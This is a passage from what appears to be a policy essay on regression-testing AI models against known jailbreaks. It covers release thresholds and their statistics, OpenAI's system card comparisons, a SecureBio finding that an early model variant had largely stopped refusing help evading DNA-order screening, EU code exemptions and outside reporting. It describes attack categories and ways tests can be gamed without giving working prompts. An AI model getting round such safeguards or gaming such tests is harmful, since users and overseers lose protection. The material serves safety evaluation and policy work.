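where m is the number of variants per technique and r is the correlation. Dividing χ² by this factor reduces it from 5.7 to about 1.0, and chance alone would produce such a result about 31% of the time. In effect, the 1,000 prompts carry as much information as 182 independent ones. The simplest remedy is to calculate one result per technique and compare those. The 3/n limit needs the same care, since 300 safe responses to rewordings of one attack are little evidence about other attacks.

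### A rule for releasing

A developer should set the release rule before seeing the results, or there will be a temptation to move the threshold. A workable rule might look like this:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| A severe entry succeeds against the full product | No release, whatever the average |
| A severe entry regresses on the bare model, but the product blocks it | Repair first, or release under a written exception |
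| Less severe failures become more common | Release only if the rise in each category is below a set margin |
| The model refuses more harmless requests | Release only if the rise is below a separate margin |

Severe entries need their own rule because one prompt in 1,000 changes the average by only a tenth of a percentage point. If that prompt reliably gets help with a weapon, anyone who learns of it can copy it. The rule has to cover a defined set of attacks, such as the suite's exact prompts, their variants and adaptive searches of a stated size. Requiring that no attack exist would stop every release, because AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

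For less severe failures, some developers might accept any increase that isn't statistically significant. Under that rule, a worse version is more likely to pass when the test suite is small. Suppose a suite of 200 prompts shows ten regressions and four repairs. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven more than 10% of the time, so the version would pass.

It is better to make the developer show that any increase is small. The 95% interval for the change in the failure rate is approximately

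(c − b)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For the suite of 200, the interval runs from −0.6 to 6.6 percentage points, so the version fails if the margin is one point. For the suite of 1,000, it runs from −3.6 to −0.4, and the version passes. If the variants are correlated as above, the interval widens to between −5.8 and 1.8, and the version fails until the developer has tested more techniques.

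The right margin depends on how much harm the failures can do, so the developer can't derive it from statistics alone. A margin of one percentage point may be reasonable for rude or mildly misleading answers but too large for help with fraud. Whatever the margin, the developer should compare each new version with the best recent version as well as the previous one. Otherwise, with a one-point margin, ten releases in a row could each be one point worse than the last and still pass, raising the failure rate by ten points.

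A strict margin will block some releases because of bad luck. The twin experiment suggests that two small models trained separately on the same recipe would typically differ by nearly 5 points. This doesn't justify a wider margin, because users would still get the more vulnerable model. If published results are taken at face value, some real releases, including Gemma 3 and Fable 5.1, would have failed under a one-point margin.

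Checking each category separately makes a chance failure more likely. If an unchanged version has a 5% chance of failing in each of 20 independent categories, it has a 64% chance of failing in at least one. When a category fails, the developer should retest it with new prompts instead of waiving the failure.

### Exceptions and reruns

Whoever grants an exception shouldn't also be responsible for the launch. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), describes a model for this, in which executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run the business that creates them. A board committee oversees both.

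The risk officer could grant exceptions for failures that the product's other safeguards block, and report each one to the committee. For every exception, the officer should record which safeguard blocks the failure and set an expiry date, so that the next version doesn't inherit the exception unnoticed.

Changes to the model or product should trigger new tests as follows:

- Any further training requires a full rerun, including a last-minute repair, because training on even harmless data can weaken refusals.
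- A new base model also requires new adaptive searches that start from scratch.
- A new input type requires jailbreaks in that form as well as the old tests.
- A changed classifier requires a full rerun on the product, though the bare model's results remain valid.

The EU code has similar triggers. Developers who sign it must update their risk report when further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer materially changes what a model can do or tends to do. If they made the change deliberately, they must complete the full risk assessment before releasing it. But the developer judges which changes are material, and a change that looks trivial can still weaken refusals.

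### How OpenAI compares its models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the most detailed recent example of a developer comparing its own models. OpenAI used regression tests to check that Astra withstands jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. It also ran the same set of attacks on Astra and two predecessors, without the product's other safeguards, and reported 95% confidence intervals. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model whose output OpenAI hadn't used in training, which helps show whether Astra can resist attacks beyond those it trained on.

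Astra refused more of these attacks than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did. But the attacker models had designed the prompts to break earlier GPT models, so the predecessors were bound to do worse, as OpenAI acknowledges. The comparison shows that Astra resists those kinds of attacks, but not whether it has weaknesses that its predecessors lacked.

A second test avoids most of this bias, because the attackers adapt to the model being tested over several turns. OpenAI reports how often a model withstands all of n attacks, for increasing values of n. This can distinguish between models with the same average failure rate. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of attempts on average. If the first fails 1% of the time on every request, it will withstand all of 100 attempts on only 37% of requests. If the second always fails on one request in 100 and never on the others, it will withstand all 100 attempts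 on 99% of requests. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, which is stronger evidence of a real improvement.

OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across system cards, because its policies, judges and test sets change. It retested older models for the new card, sometimes using later versions than it first released. That makes the new comparison fairer, but outsiders still can't combine scores from different cards to track change over time. Fan and colleagues recommend tying every trust score to one checkpoint and date, and not carrying it forward without a new measurement.

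Two of OpenAI's choices would make some regressions harder to see. It retired two older tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, because recent models nearly always pass them. Unless OpenAI still runs those tests privately, they can't show that an old failure has returned. When Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful requests that include images, OpenAI noted only that the regression was not statistically significant. An upper limit on how much worse Astra might be would have been more informative.

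OpenAI also tests smaller releases. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on an October update, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra, both have sections on jailbreaks. Only the first has a separate section on attacks over several turns.

### A regression found before release

The clearest public case of a regression caught in time is in GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, an independent group that evaluates biological risks, describes its tests of the model in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One benchmark measures how often a model refuses to help evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. With the biology classifiers switched off, pre-release versions of earlier models had refused every request, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%.

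SecureBio reported this to OpenAI on October 30. A week later, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all the requests. OpenAI released the model on November 17. Every variant with the full product safeguards had refused throughout, so a test of the product alone would have missed the problem. SecureBio considers the model's own refusals important because an attacker might bypass the classifiers and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users.

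Under the rule proposed above, this regression would have required a repair or a written exception, and OpenAI repaired it. It is less clear how broad the repair was, because the 100% figure comes from the benchmark that revealed the failure, and a narrow repair could achieve the same score. SecureBio also worked on the model for only about 15 business days and had the updated variant for only the last week. The EU code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most evaluations.

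### When the EU code accepts older evidence

According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few developers whose models pose "systemic risk". These developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they define. They must test their safeguards against attacks, including jailbreaks, and consider how far anyone has circumvented them. They must also report how a model's scores compare across versions.

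The code treats large enough samples and repeated runs as signs of a sound evaluation, but it sets no minimum for either. It also doesn't specifically require developers to rerun the attacks that broke their previous model.

A developer can skip some work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older reference model. According to the code's appendices, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the reference model must have completed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

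The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on short tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

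A model that qualifies doesn't need testing by independent outsiders before release. The developer also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards or publish a summary of its risk report.

Whether a new version can pass because it is no more capable than the older model depends on why the older model was acceptable. If the older model was too weak to give dangerous help, an equally weak successor needs little new testing, because even a perfect jailbreak would yield nothing dangerous. If the older model could give such help and was acceptable only because of its safeguards, capability tests can't establish that the successor is as safe, because even repeating the same pretraining can change where a model is vulnerable.

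GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on SecureBio's tests of biological ability, a few points better on some and worse on others. But on one benchmark, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra had almost stopped refusing on its own. Outside testing found this regression, and the exemption would let a developer skip such testing for a model that qualified.

The condition about known differences is the weakest of the three, because a developer who hasn't rerun the old jailbreaks may not know of any. The code partly compensates by requiring a wide safety margin for uncertainty. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has up to six months to find another or complete the skipped work, and the newer model can stay on sale during that time. Requiring a rerun of the safeguard tests as a fourth condition would fix most of this weakness with little extra work.

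### Reports from outside as a source of tests

Developers can't rely only on their own searches for new entries. The code lists bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws), anonymous reporting channels and public leaderboards as ways to monitor a model after release, though it requires none of them in particular. It forbids developers to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, including respecting the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases.

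That limit gives a developer about six weeks to respond. Anthropic trained and deployed its classifier against the Amazon jailbreak in less than three weeks, but retraining a main model may take longer. The developer should add the entry to the suite when it receives the report, even if the repair comes later.

The code also forbids developers to train on outside evaluators' test inputs or outputs without permission, which helps keep those prompts valid as tests. Because a developer may want to use them to repair the model, the agreement with the evaluator should cover both testing and training in advance.

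Serious incidents could also supply entries. When a model contributes to one, the developer must give regulators an analysis of the causes, including the inputs used and any safeguards circumvented. The developer must also keep the records for at least five years. These reports don't automatically reach other developers, whose models may have the same weakness.

Shared identifiers would help with that. In software, an identifier lets everyone who uses a product check whether a particular flaw affects it. A jailbreak identifier would have to refer to a technique and list exact prompts under it, because techniques keep working longer than individual prompts do. If the technique starts working again, the old identifier should apply, so that the regression isn't mistaken for a new flaw, as the OpenSSH regression was. Developers could share the details privately so that the public entry doesn't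 show attackers how to use the technique.

People who work for bounties look for the kinds of attack that earn money, so a test suite built from their reports will cover those kinds best. The reports also omit the failed attempts before each success. Anthropic recorded attempts as well as successes in its paid testing, so it could compare successive classifiers.

### Should regression suites be mandatory?

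The case for legally requiring reruns of old tests is that developers gain from an early release while other people bear much of the harm from a jailbreak. Voluntary testing also leaves obvious gaps. An old public jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4, and replaying it once could have revealed the problem. Software companies can point to a competitor's published flaws, but outsiders can rarely tell whether an AI developer reran its old tests.

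Cost is the weakest objection to requiring replay. Running 1,000 prompts 59 times on two versions takes 118,000 responses, fewer than Xu and Wu collected for one academic study. Adaptive searches, outside experts and human checks of the judge cost much more, and the expense is hardest on small companies. A requirement could exempt models too weak to give dangerous help, the same reason the EU's exemption is sensible in such cases.

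False assurance is a more serious problem. Gemma 4, for example, withstood nearly all stored attacks but did much worse against a fresh search. If a law treated withstanding stored attacks as proof of safety, a developer could skip the fresh search, and customers might trust the model more than they should. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring developers to report the size and results of their fresh searches, rather than by issuing certificates.

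The hardest objection to answer is that developers could game the test. They could train on the required prompts, choose a lenient judge or make the model refuse anything that resembles a test. Secret prompts, independent judges and harmless prompts included as controls make each of these harder. But if the law required each company to test against its own past failures, the companies that searched most thoroughly would face the longest test suites, and others could pass by finding little. So outside reports of failures would have to enter the suite automatically, and an auditor would need to check that developers hadn't removed them.

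It seems justified to require developers of the most capable models to record every confirmed failure, retest for it in each new version and disclose the results to a regulator. A single government test that every model must pass seems much less justified, because developers would soon train for it and it would cover only known attacks.
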